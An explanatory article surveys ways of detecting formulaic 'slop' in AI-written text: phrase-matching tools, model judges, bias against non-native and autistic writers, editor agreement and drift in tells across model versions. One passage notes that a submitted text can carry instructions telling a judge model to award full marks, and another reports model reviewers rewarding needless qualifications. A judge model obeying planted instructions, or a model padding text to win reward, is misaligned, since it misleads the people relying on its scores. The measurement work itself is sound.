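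Someone revising a single article may need only the matches, not a score. *LLM cliché highlighter* (Willison, 2026) presents a small tool that colours and counts phrases such as "no fluff, no filler, no jargon" but gives no verdict on the text. *SlopScoreTool* calculates a score, but its documentation describes the located matches as the real product, and the tool compares two drafts without ranking them.

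### Judging models that follow a rubric

A developer can also give the text to a language model along with a rubric, a written set of criteria to score. Tramel drew some of slop-guard's entries from such a rubric, in which a judge gives a score from 0 to 15 over five criteria, including neutral tone and formulaic structure. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a fiction benchmark in which seven language models each scored every story on 16 questions about qualities such as plot, character and originality. The final score was the mean of their ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

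Model judges can check for faults that no list of phrases covers. *Slop detection, not AI detection* (2026) introduces Slopcheck, a model-based checker. It examines style separately from substance because an editor needs to know whether a passage repeats an idea or uses polished wording to hide a missing fact.

This ability takes money and time. The counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained wrote 102,400 rollouts. Grading each one once with a panel of seven judges would take more than 700,000 calls, even if each judge answered all its questions in one call. Slop-guard takes a few milliseconds per blog post. At 5 milliseconds per rollout, it would check them all in under ten minutes on one processor, without calling a model. Even so, Tramel suggests using a faster, compiled version for training.

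Slop-guard is also more repeatable than a judge, since the same release with the same settings always gives a text the same score. Averaging several judges or several calls reduces the variation in a judge's scores but requires more calls. The fiction benchmark's later versions stopped giving absolute grades.

A rule-based score is repeatable only while the rules stay the same. Slop-guard's first packaged release had about 80 patterns, far fewer than the current one. Users can also refit the rules to a collection of texts in a style they want, so two people running the same release may get different scores. Anyone who reports a score should include the version and settings. A checker called defluff makes this easier by computing a hash of its word list, a short code that changes whenever the list does. The developer of a judge needs to keep a similar record of the model, rubric and prompt.

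The rules are also more transparent than a judge model. For each match, slop-guard shows the matched words, their context, the points deducted and a suggestion, such as replacing "seamless" with whatever the writer specifically means. An editor who thinks "robust" is the right word can see that it lost 2 points and ignore the deduction. A judge's rubric is just as easy to read, but the weight the model gave each sentence is hidden. The model can be prompted to generate an explanation, but it may not match what determined the score.

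A judge is also open to interference that doesn't affect string matching. *The architecture of an open-source slop detector* (2026), a companion piece on Slopcheck, points out that a submitted document can contain instructions that try to redirect the analysis. A sentence telling the reader to award full marks might influence a judge, but slop-guard would only search it for patterns.

A rubric also does not ensure that a judge measures what readers value. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the matter, gives the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. A rubric could check whether the text is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dull poem would pass all three tests. Questions about imagery or surprise would help, but then the score depends on the judge's taste, and a model may give high scores to expressions that tire human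 readers.

Some tools combine the two methods. PolicyLayer's *Slop Cop MCP server* lists a fast check that uses only regular expressions and simple language analysis, and a fuller one that adds a model and covers 48 rules. The model checks for habits such as exaggerated stakes and summaries repeated at every level of a text. A developer with thousands of rollouts could run the fast check on all of them and send a random sample to the model. Sending only the flagged texts would be cheaper, but the model would never check the bad texts that the fast check missed.

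## How often do the rules flag good human writing?

The seven essays that Tramel used to set slop-guard's constants give a first idea of how the program treats good human prose.

| Text | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Atwood (2007) | 1,302 | 91 |
| Luu (2015) | 2,141 | 88 |
| Gabriel (1989) | 1,672 | 83 |
| Graham, on makers' schedules (2009) | 1,183 | 82 |
| Graham, on things that don't scale (2013) | 4,424 | 81 |
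| Norvig (2001) | 2,757 | 63 |
| Hamming (1986) | 14,454 | 39 |
| Unedited ChatGPT article | 1,261 | 12 |

Five of the seven human texts count as clean, and all seven score well above the ChatGPT article. But the repetitive, AI-assisted blog post that prompted the program's revision scored 45, and Hamming's lecture scored lower, so any cutoff low enough to pass the lecture would also pass the post.

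The three "X, not Y" contrasts that Tramel cites as the reason for Norvig's score of 63 explain only part of it. For a text of this length, a score of 63 means about 32 penalty points. The contrasts count 1 point each, and with the surcharge for repetition they account for between 6 and 18 of the 32. Without the surcharge, the essay would still score only 66 to 78.

To explain Hamming's score of 39, Tramel points to habits of speech, such as five uses of "on the other hand", which is a normal number for a long lecture. But the program deducts only 15 points for five listed phrases, and a text of 14,454 words must lose about 340 to score 39. The surcharge is a more likely cause, because it grows with the number of contrasts in the whole text. At Norvig's rate, a lecture this long would contain about 16 contrasts, and it would lose at least 316 points for those alone under the two harsher readings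 of the surcharge. Tramel does warn that the program suits blog-length prose and will mark down longer texts even when the writing is fine.

Seven texts are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if they were a random sample of good essays, two failures in seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. They are not a random sample, since two are by the same author and Tramel tuned the formula to suit all seven. The five passes are therefore weak evidence of how the program would treat another essay. The two failures are more informative, because those essays failed even after the tuning.

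Tramel also ran the program on 9,000 documents from a collection of public-domain American newspapers. Most scores fell between 80 and 100, and Tramel attributes the long tail of lower scores to formulaic transitions and repeated constructions. Tramel does not report what share fell below 80, and nobody judged whether the low-scoring articles were badly written. Old newspapers are also an easy test in one respect, because several of the rules look for things they don't contain, such as bulleted lists with bold headings and offers of further help. Software documentation written by people would probably score lower.

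The correlation between score and length in the newspapers was −0.134, so a straight-line relationship with length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. This is reassuring for newspaper articles, but it is weak evidence about a 14,000-word lecture unless the collection has many documents that long.

### Checking one construction by hand

A good text can score low because the rules made mistakes or because it contains the patterns, and someone has to read the matches to find out which. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, did this in Italian for "not X but Y". Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting something one has just said, often by replacing it with something stronger. For example, Cicero tells the Senate that Catiline lives, then corrects himself to say that Catiline even comes into the Senate.

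Boggia's program searches for the Italian frame "non X, ma Y", but people also use these words for ordinary contrasts. In English, "the fault was not the pump but the valve" replaces one claim with another, while "It did not rain, but we stayed indoors" uses "not" and "but" without correcting a claim.

The test set had 206 passages of about 150 words each. People wrote or spoke 180 of them, in conversations, philosophy articles, novels, news reports and Reddit posts, and language models wrote the other 26. Boggia and a second annotator, Francesco Schembari, independently marked which candidates were genuine corrections and then settled their disagreements.

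They had agreed on 66% of the labels, which sounds better than it is, since two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Boggia reports a kappa of 0.35, which implies that chance would have produced about 48% agreement. The answer key is therefore uncertain, because two careful readers often disagreed about what counts as a correction.

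The program made 51 matches, of which 23 were genuine according to that key. Its precision, the share of matches that are correct, was therefore 0.45. It found 23 of the 44 genuine corrections, a recall of 0.52. Boggia calls this "high-recall", which overstates the result. The program did worst on transcribed speech, where it found one of the seven corrections. Five of the six it missed used other markers, such as "cioè" ("that is") or "diciamo" ("let's say").

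Precision was also much higher on model text (0.82) than on human text (0.17). Given the totals, that means 18 of 22 matches were correct in the model passages and 5 of 29 in the human ones. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The models mostly used the frame for its textbook purpose, while people mostly used it for plain contrast.

### What the errors do to a frequency ratio

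If a rule makes more false matches in human text than in model text, the human rate looks too high and the gap between the two looks too small. The rate of genuine uses is:

genuine rate = match rate × precision / recall

Suppose a rule finds 20 matches per 10,000 words of model text and 10 per 10,000 words of human text, a frequency ratio of 2. With Boggia's precisions, only about 16.4 of the model matches and 1.7 of the human matches are genuine. If recall is the same for both kinds of text, it cancels out, and the true ratio is about 9.5.

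Recall may well differ between human and model text, since people correct themselves in so many other ways. If the rule found 80% of the models' corrections but only 40% of people's, the genuine rates would be 20.5 for models and 4.3 for people, a ratio of about 4.7. Boggia gives recall by genre but not separately for human and model text, so we don't know the right adjustment. On either assumption, the raw ratio of 2 is much too low.

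English has the same problem. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared computational-linguistics papers from 2019 with papers from 2026, many of which they expect had help from language models. They had a language model check 50 matches of each pattern from each year. For "X, not Y", the construction behind slop-guard's contrast rule, the model judged 38% of the 2019 matches genuine, against 94% of those from 2026. A human check of 20 matches from each year gave 35% and 75%. Some of the 2019 errors came from extracting text from PDF files, so style doesn't explain the whole difference.

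The raw rate of "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201 per 1,000 words, a factor of about 4. After correction for false matches, the factor is about 9 or 10, depending on the check used. The pattern produces false matches because a comma followed by "not" can mean many things. "Rather than" has one meaning, and every match in the sample was genuine in both years, so its count needed no correction.

A genuine match can still be a false alarm if the sentence is good. Two of the paper's authors read 248 uses of "rather than" from 2019 without knowing the year. One found four of them annoying, and the other found none. By either reader's judgment, a program that deducted points for every use would have been wrong at least 98% of the time.

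### The case for a separate target in each genre

Boggia also measured how often three sizes of Anthropic's Claude use the construction in English, and divided the models' rate in each genre by the human rate in that genre to get an index. An index of 1 means the models use it as often as people do.

| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words | Model rate per 10,000 words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
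| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The models use the construction more than people do in speeches and less in casual answers, but, as Boggia acknowledges, neither difference is significant after correcting for multiple tests. The p-values for those two genres are 0.03 and 0.05, and the other five are far from significant. With seven separate tests, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will reach 0.05 even if the models and the people don't differ. A standard correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.007.

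The human samples are also narrow. The argumentative essays are all from Mill's *On Liberty*, and the speeches include Lincoln's and Jefferson's, so some of the differences may be due to the age of the texts. No one checked the English version of the program by hand, either. If its precision were as uneven as the Italian version's, the index for informal answers would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8, and most of the apparent underuse would disappear. The index for oratory would also rise, to about 11.

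The argument for genre-specific targets depends only on human rates differing between genres, not on either result. These rates seem to differ a great deal, from 1.2 per 10,000 words in the encyclopaedia to 17.2 in Mill. A checker with a single limit of 10 per 10,000 words would flag Mill but pass an encyclopaedia article that used the construction 8 times per 10,000 words, more than six times the usual encyclopaedia rate.

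A target of zero would be even worse, because more than a third of the 2019 papers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' collection contain "rather than" at least once, and a rule that banned it would flag them all. Boggia argues that correction often makes an argument clearer and more honest, and that the emphatic kind suits a keynote speech but would grate in a hospital discharge summary. The target should therefore be an index of 1 in each genre. Boggia's adapter, which was trained to remove the construction almost entirely, overshot that target.

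In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked at what a ban on "not X, but Y" would remove. For each use of the Mandarin form, they asked whether the context gave a reason to reject X and whether rejecting it added anything. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" passes if the user has just upgraded the CPU to no effect. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the first half of the sentence is unnecessary.

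By this test, 64% of 33 human uses served a purpose, compared with 46% of 307 uses by commercial models. The comparison is tentative because the difference is just below the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and a language model assigned the labels before the researchers audited them. The models' figure matters more here because it means that nearly half the uses a blanket ban would remove from their text served a purpose.

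These results also show a weakness in using the human rate as a target. A model could match it exactly and still use every contrast where none is needed. The target limits how often the construction appears, but someone still has to read the sentences in context to judge whether they belong.

Tuning a model to match the human rate can also leave it making far more genuine corrections than people do. Boggia puts the human rate in Italian oratory at about 14 matches per 10,000 words. With a precision of 0.17, only 2.4 of those are genuine. A model tuned to produce the same 14 matches, with a precision of 0.82, would make 11.5 genuine corrections, almost five times as many. Before setting the target, a developer should check a sample of matches from each side by hand and adjust both rates for precision.

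### Writers whose ordinary English is on the list

How often the rules flag human writing varies between communities as well as genres. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham, who wrote two of the essays in Tramel's calibration set, posted that the word "delve" in a stranger's email was a sign of ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, collects some of the replies. Several came from Nigerians, one of whom wrote that their schools had taught them to use such words in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Another person replied that people who learn English mainly from books tend to use bookish words.

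The journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT got "delve" from the African workers who helped to train it, because the word is common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi checked a large corpus of online news and found the highest rates of "delve into" in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not in those of Nigeria or Ghana. News differs from business English, so the finding doesn't completely refute Hern, but it doesn't support the idea that the word is distinctively African.

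Two words from slop-guard's list are enough to lower a 500-word letter's score to 73, which is outside the clean band. A writer who learned formal English from textbooks could easily use that many in the opening paragraph. Some people have already started to avoid the words. According to The Star's *How can you tell if something’s been written by ChatGPT?* (2025), Zina Ward, who co-wrote a study of the rise of "delve", now changes the word in drafts because of the stigma.

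The larger studies of unfairness to groups of writers have tested authorship detectors, which work differently from pattern libraries. The best known is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). On average, the seven detectors it tested wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. Like chatbots, learners with a limited vocabulary choose predictable words.

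Unlike the detectors, pattern libraries might well pass learners who write plainly and flag those who use impressive words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors' error rate fell to 12%, but the same rewriting would presumably have added words from slop-guard's list.

Those detectors are now old, and newer tests give a more mixed picture. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils, more than 10,000 of whom were still learning English. Most detectors flagged the learners more often, but only four showed an effect that was both statistically reliable and large enough to meet the study's own standard for a meaningful one. Most detectors flagged poorer pupils slightly less often than richer ones.

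Whether human writing is wrongly flagged can depend more on the detector than on anything about the writer. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. The share of pre-ChatGPT manuscripts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Editing by a native speaker raised one detector's error rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. These results show that the detectors respond to style, but the study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it couldn't measure whether non-native speakers are wrongly flagged more often.

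Autistic writers have also reported being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted when the researchers cut every post to 300 words. However, they had to guess who was autistic based on the forum, and the detector is long out of date.

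*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian text, criticises this kind of research for looking only at attributes of the writer, such as native language or dialect. The conditions people write under may also matter. For example, if learners more often write to a fixed exam template, the template could explain part of the detectors' higher error rate on their text.

A developer could use the same school essays to test a pattern library. They could run slop-guard on essays by learners and fluent writers on the same topics, compare the share in each group that scores below 80, and see which rules produce any gap. If a few formal words account for most of the gap, the developer can reduce the penalty for those words or whitelist them.

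When the list is used as a training penalty, false alarms teach the model to avoid the way some of its users write. A developer whose model drafts business letters for people in Lagos or Kuala Lumpur should use letters written by people there as the human baseline.

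## Do the flagged patterns match what readers call bad writing?

Hamming's lecture is good even though it matches many patterns, and the patterns also miss some bad writing, such as the useless advice at the end of the beekeeping paragraph. To find out how well the patterns identify bad writing in general, a developer has to compare their matches with readers' judgements. Shaib and colleagues, who built their taxonomy of slop from experts' definitions, recorded such judgements in detail.

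### How experts define slop

The researchers asked 19 people what slop means and which features of a text they associate with it. Six worked on language technology, five worked in writing, and the others came from machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Eight had never come across the word in connection with AI. The researchers labelled the ideas in each answer and merged similar labels. The most common complaint was irrelevance, which nine people mentioned. Seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition, but only two mentioned formulaic templates.

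Five professional copy-editors tried out the labels on 20 texts and discussed the ones they had understood differently. That led to these seven categories, shown with examples from the paper, some of them shortened:

| Category | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Repeated words or points, formulaic templates | "The project was a success. The team accomplished their goals successfully." |
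| Tone | Wordy, unnatural, needlessly technical or too formal | "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry." |
| Density | Many words, little information | "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation" |
| Coherence | Sentences or paragraphs that don't connect | Remarks on polar bears, ice cream and Arctic ice, with no argument linking them |
| Bias | A one-sided claim, or no point of view where the text needs one | A film review that gives the budget and star rating but no opinion |
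| Relevance | Content that doesn't address the request | Asked how to improve a marathon time, an answer lists the health benefits of running |
| Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | A study credited to a Harvard researcher who does not exist |

The table is ordered roughly from the faults a pattern list detects best to those it detects worst. A program can count how often "success" recurs, and a regular expression can find every sentence shaped like "Dr. Smith, a researcher at Oxford University, found that". Whether a list can detect a fault of tone depends on the wording. It could include "aforementioned", but the puddle sentence is odd only because nobody would say it that way. A list can also detect low density when the padding is a stock phrase.

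A pattern library has almost no way to detect incoherence or bias. It cannot detect irrelevance or factual errors, as the beekeeping paragraph showed. At best, a rule for "studies show" may point to a claim worth checking.

### Editors agree more about passages than about whole texts

Three of the copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, went on to the main study. Each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries; 45 of the articles and 10 of the answers were the same for all three. People wrote some of the articles and models wrote the rest, sometimes with prompts to avoid the usual signs of AI. The editors first decided whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages.

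The editors' overall verdicts hardly agreed. On average they called 36% of the articles slop, but Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is uncommon, so Shaib and colleagues also computed Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less affected by this problem, and got values between 0.07 and 0.21. If each editor used the label at the average rate, both measures imply that any two editors gave the same verdict on roughly 50% to 60% of the texts.

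The editors agreed more about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of what one editor marked overlapped with what another marked. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the calculation counts a text as perfect agreement when neither editor marked anything in it, and because one editor marked more than three times as many passages as another, which makes overlap more likely. Even so, the figures seem to give more support to a tool that points to weak passages than to one that grades the whole text.

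Agreement also varied by category. AC1 was 0.75 for factual errors, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density and 0.51 for coherence, but only 0.24 for relevance and tone, and 0.15 for structure. These editors often disagreed about whether repetition was a fault, even though a program can count it exactly. The figure for structure is doubtful, though, because the paper gives 0.51 for the news articles alone, and the counts behind the two figures can't both be right.

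The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a slop verdict changed with the marks in each category. Relevance had the largest coefficient, followed by density and tone. For news articles, the significant predictors were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. For search answers, they were factual errors and structure. Structure includes repetition and templates, which a pattern list detects best, so these faults helped to predict the verdict on search answers but not on news. The editors marked faults after giving their verdict, so an editor who had just called an article slop may have looked harder for faults in it.

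### Can a program or a model stand in for the editors?

Shaib and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the editors' verdicts from features a program can compute. The best ones used only grammatical features, such as the mix of parts of speech and the depth of the sentence structure. They scored 0.64 and 0.68 on the ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and authorship detectors have reportedly scored 0.95. Features based on words did worse. An editor's verdict is evidently much harder to predict than whether a machine wrote the text.

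Language models did poorly too, even with the editors' guide in the prompt. GPT-5 flagged 8% of the texts as slop, compared with 34% for the editors. The editors had also flagged only 38% of the texts GPT-5 picked, barely more than the 34% expected from random flagging, and GPT-5 missed 88% of the texts the editors had flagged.

The researchers also prompted GPT-5 to look for one category at a time. It then marked something in 80% of the articles, against 82% for the editors. Its precision was 0.81, about what a model would get by picking articles at random, because the editors had marked a passage in 82% of them. The researchers nevertheless read the similar percentages as broad agreement about which articles contain slop.

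A much smaller model, trained on the editors' annotations and similar data, was better at locating faults. About 32% of the text it marked was also marked by an editor, compared with 14% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may do better. But the editors disagree among themselves, so no judge can agree closely with all of them.

### Measuring padding

Padding is text that a reader could skip without missing anything. A program can find some of it by counting phrases that announce what comes next ("let's look at why this matters") or introduce a restatement ("in other words"). It can find some other restatements by looking for sentences that share most of their words, but it will miss those that use different words.

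*Science or Slop?* (2026) measures repetition across whole AI-generated papers and compares it with repetition in papers by people. The AI drafts scored 0.40 above the human average for redundancy. After three rounds of a revision method aimed at slop, they scored 0.40 below it, and across the study's six measures they were further from the human papers than before. A paper needs some repetition because the abstract, results and conclusion all have to state the main finding, so the human rate is a better target than zero, as it is for contrasts.

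A program can check whether an answer meets a requested length. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks, each with a target word range. It measures excess length by dividing an answer's word count by the upper limit and subtracting 1, with a minimum of 0, so a reply of 105 words to a request for at most 70 has an excess of 0.5. A model's score is based on its average excess, so a few very long replies can dominate it. Although DeepSeek V4 Pro's typical reply was well under the limit, it got the worst length score of the 18, mainly because of three replies of more than 2,100 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70.

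A reply within the limit can still be mostly padding, so some measures are meant to estimate how much information the words carry. Shaib and colleagues use one called propositional idea density, which counts the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions in a text and divides by the number of words. "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation" has six such words out of ten. "Feed the bees two litres of syrup in September" has only three out of nine, though it is more informative. The full method adjusts the counts for certain word sequences, but an empty adjective can still count as an idea.

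Phrase lists are worst at catching padding made of ordinary words. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied one kind, the needless qualification, in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise each one to hold up under peer review. Another model then compared every sentence with the original paragraph and flagged qualifications that the original did not support, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that". None of those words is on a typical phrase list, and in some papers the same qualification would be justified.

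In paragraphs that analyse results, the authors' own text had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08 and GPT-6-astra's had 1.30. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added almost none. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers. Most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader no new information, but the model was mostly right when it withdrew a claim altogether.

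Human readers in a small study found such rewrites harder to read, but models acting as reviewers gave them higher scores. The models gave lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. A reward based on a model reviewer could therefore encourage padding that makes text worse for people.

Cutting words can also make a text harder to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) drew on earlier reading experiments and did not test readers themselves. Those experiments link several constructions to slower or more effortful reading, including stacked nouns ("reader-patience budget"), long gaps between related words, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites"). All nine recent models they compared with human writing overuse such subjects, and most also stack more nouns in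 conversation. Several of these constructions save words, and a model they trained under a length penalty moved towards shorter, less human-like forms. A developer who penalises length to reduce padding could end up with overly compressed prose.

### What professional writers correct

Another way to learn what bothers readers is to have writers edit generated prose. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers, most with degrees in creative writing, to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most of the paragraphs were fiction, and the prompt had told the models to avoid clichés.

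The writers made 8,035 edits and put each in a category. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest were for ornate prose, a lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses. A pattern list could include a cliché such as "settled over her like a heavy blanket". It would be less useful against unnecessary exposition such as "a silent reminder of everything it once meant", because the wording will be different in the next story.

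The study also shows how often writers object to a pattern that models overuse. The researchers looked for sequences of parts of speech that were more common in the models' paragraphs than in the published human paragraphs the prompts were based on. The writers edited 54% of the phrases shaped like "a mix of pride and", but only 27% of those shaped like "the weight of past grievances". They would have edited some of these phrases regardless of the pattern, since they made about eight edits per paragraph.

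The writers also rated each paragraph. Highly rated paragraphs needed fewer corrections for clichés and awkward wording than low-rated ones, but about as many for unnecessary exposition and vagueness. In fiction, a count of stock phrases may therefore track quality to some extent.

When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they often chose the same passages but gave different reasons. One labelled "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché and cut it to "The numbers stared back", while another deleted the phrase as redundant.

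People who revise a model's draft to sound like themselves seem to leave many of the flagged patterns in. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited drafts written by a model, and their versions had five times as many contractions. But they seldom removed words associated with AI, even ones that were much more common in the drafts than in text written without a model, and they removed only 23% of the em dashes. This doesn't prove that they liked what they left in, since they may not have noticed it.

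### Do readers prefer the edited text?

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* tested whether the edits improved the paragraphs by asking 12 of the writers to rank three versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which. The versions were the model's original, a writer's edit, and one in which a model rewrote the faulty passages after seeing examples of the writers' corrections. The writers' edits had an average rank of about 1.5 (1 is best), the model's edits 1.99, and the originals about 2.5.

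In half of the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked, and in the other half it had to find the faults itself. Its edits had the same average rank in both cases, so its ability to detect faults did not limit the quality of its edits. It simplified ornate sentences well, changing "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused". But it was bad at adding missing detail and sometimes replaced one cliché with another, so finding a cliché with a pattern library does not ensure that the rewrite will be better.

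These rankings are only indirect evidence for removing patterns, because the judges had already corrected the same kinds of fault in other paragraphs and the edits changed much more than stock wording. A cleaner test would remove only the listed patterns and show both versions to readers without telling them which was which. In one test, Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications, but the scores came from models rather than readers.

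Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on the writers' ratings and on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with the edited version counted as better. On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, the model picked the text that human judges preferred 74% of the time, compared with 65% for an AI detector called Pangram and 41% for GPT-4o. Pangram did well at choosing between a human text and a machine one, but it was close to guessing when both texts had the same kind of author, so its scores gave little information about quality beyond whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

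The researchers then tried the reward model on new drafts. For each of 100 drafts, a model wrote 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average rank was 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit. Writers preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less on the reward model's 10-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. Small differences in such a reward are therefore weak evidence of which text a writer would prefer, but training still uses them.

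The reward model's scores also agree poorly with the judgments of other groups of readers. Shaib and colleagues found that the scores correlated at only 0.25 with their editors' verdicts on news and 0.15 on search answers. On the part of the benchmark that came from a public voting site, the model agreed with the voters 51% of the time, no better than chance.

Readers without training in writing may like different things than trained readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert human writers with imitations by models. When the models had only a prompt, readers with creative writing degrees preferred the human excerpts, while other college-educated readers preferred the AI ones. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more about quality, with an agreement score of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the other readers. In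 a pilot study in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters often preferred a model's revision of scientific text to the human original, especially for clarity and excitement, although people interviewed for the study were negative about AI writing.

Low agreement among general readers also makes it hard to check a pattern score against their votes. Roongta and colleagues run a website where visitors compare two outputs and choose the sloppier one. With 142 to 181 comparisons for each model, the results were too noisy to confirm or contradict the ranking from their pattern counts. A developer who wants to validate a list needs many more votes, or a smaller panel of readers who share a standard. If the panel consists of trained writers, the list may penalise habits that most of the model's users like.

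## Does a library built on one model work on another?

A pattern library built on one model works only partly on another, because models share only some of their habits. A list can lose more than a third of its coverage when applied to the same company's next model.

### Tells that belong to one family

In its September 2026 comparison with human articles, Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells in nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Of these, 65% occurred in only one family. One model from each shows the contrast:

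| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical wording | "rather than", "not simply" | "single most", "less like a _ and more like" | "furthermore", "absolutely" |
| Example of overuse | Corrective phrasing, 12 times the human rate | "Less like a _ and more like", 105 times | Intensifiers, 13 times |
| Em dashes | Far fewer than people use | About as many | Far fewer |
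| Mannered prose | 1.2 times the human score | About 2.5 times | About 2.5 times |

Mannered prose uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. That row is less certain than the others because its scores came from a language model, Claude Opus 5, rather than from counting.

The 65% figure sets rough limits on how much of one family's list would work on another. Suppose the three families have equally long lists. If every shared tell occurs in all three families, one family's list covers 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65/3), or about 62%, of another's. If every shared tell occurs in exactly two families, the coverage is only about 26%. The true figure should be between these two.

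Graphite's twofold rule probably makes the model families look more different than they are. If Claude uses a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and GPT uses it at 1.9 times, the phrase counts as a tell for Claude alone, though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

Models can also share a habit but word it differently. Astra's "not simply", Opus 5's "less like a _ and more like" and Opus 5.5's "not only about" all describe a thing by contrast with something else. Describing the habit to a judge may therefore work better across models than matching any of the exact phrases, although Graphite did not test this.

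### From one version to the next

Graphite found about 3,700 tells in GPT-6 Astra, slightly more than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models shared 45% of the tells found in either of them. To see what this means for someone with a list built on Sol, suppose each model has N tells and S of them are shared. The combined list then has 2N − S tells, so:

S / (2N − S) = 0.45, which gives S = 2 × 0.45 × N / 1.45 ≈ 0.62N

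Sol's list would contain about 62% of Astra's tells. It would lack the other 1,400 or so, and about as many of its entries would be phrases that Astra doesn't overuse.

These figures are based on the number of patterns, not how often each one occurs, so the share of matches lost could be larger or smaller than 38%. Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol, and Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra. An old list would miss most of what readers notice if the missing patterns are mostly frequent phrases, but very little of it if they are mostly rare.

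An old list also makes comparisons unfair. If a developer scored both models with Sol's list, it would miss more than a third of Astra's habits, so Astra would probably look cleaner even though it has slightly more tells. A fair comparison needs a list that covers the tells of both models.

Graphite concludes that tells shift between versions but don't go away. That is true of each release, but the number of tells has fallen across the Claude series. Franzen gives Graphite's counts as 3,746 for Opus 4, 3,059 for Opus 4.6, 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5, a drop of about a third overall. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was small, and Opus 5.5 has new habits. According to Graphite, it uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, while Opus 5 uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5.

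### Overused words that most models share

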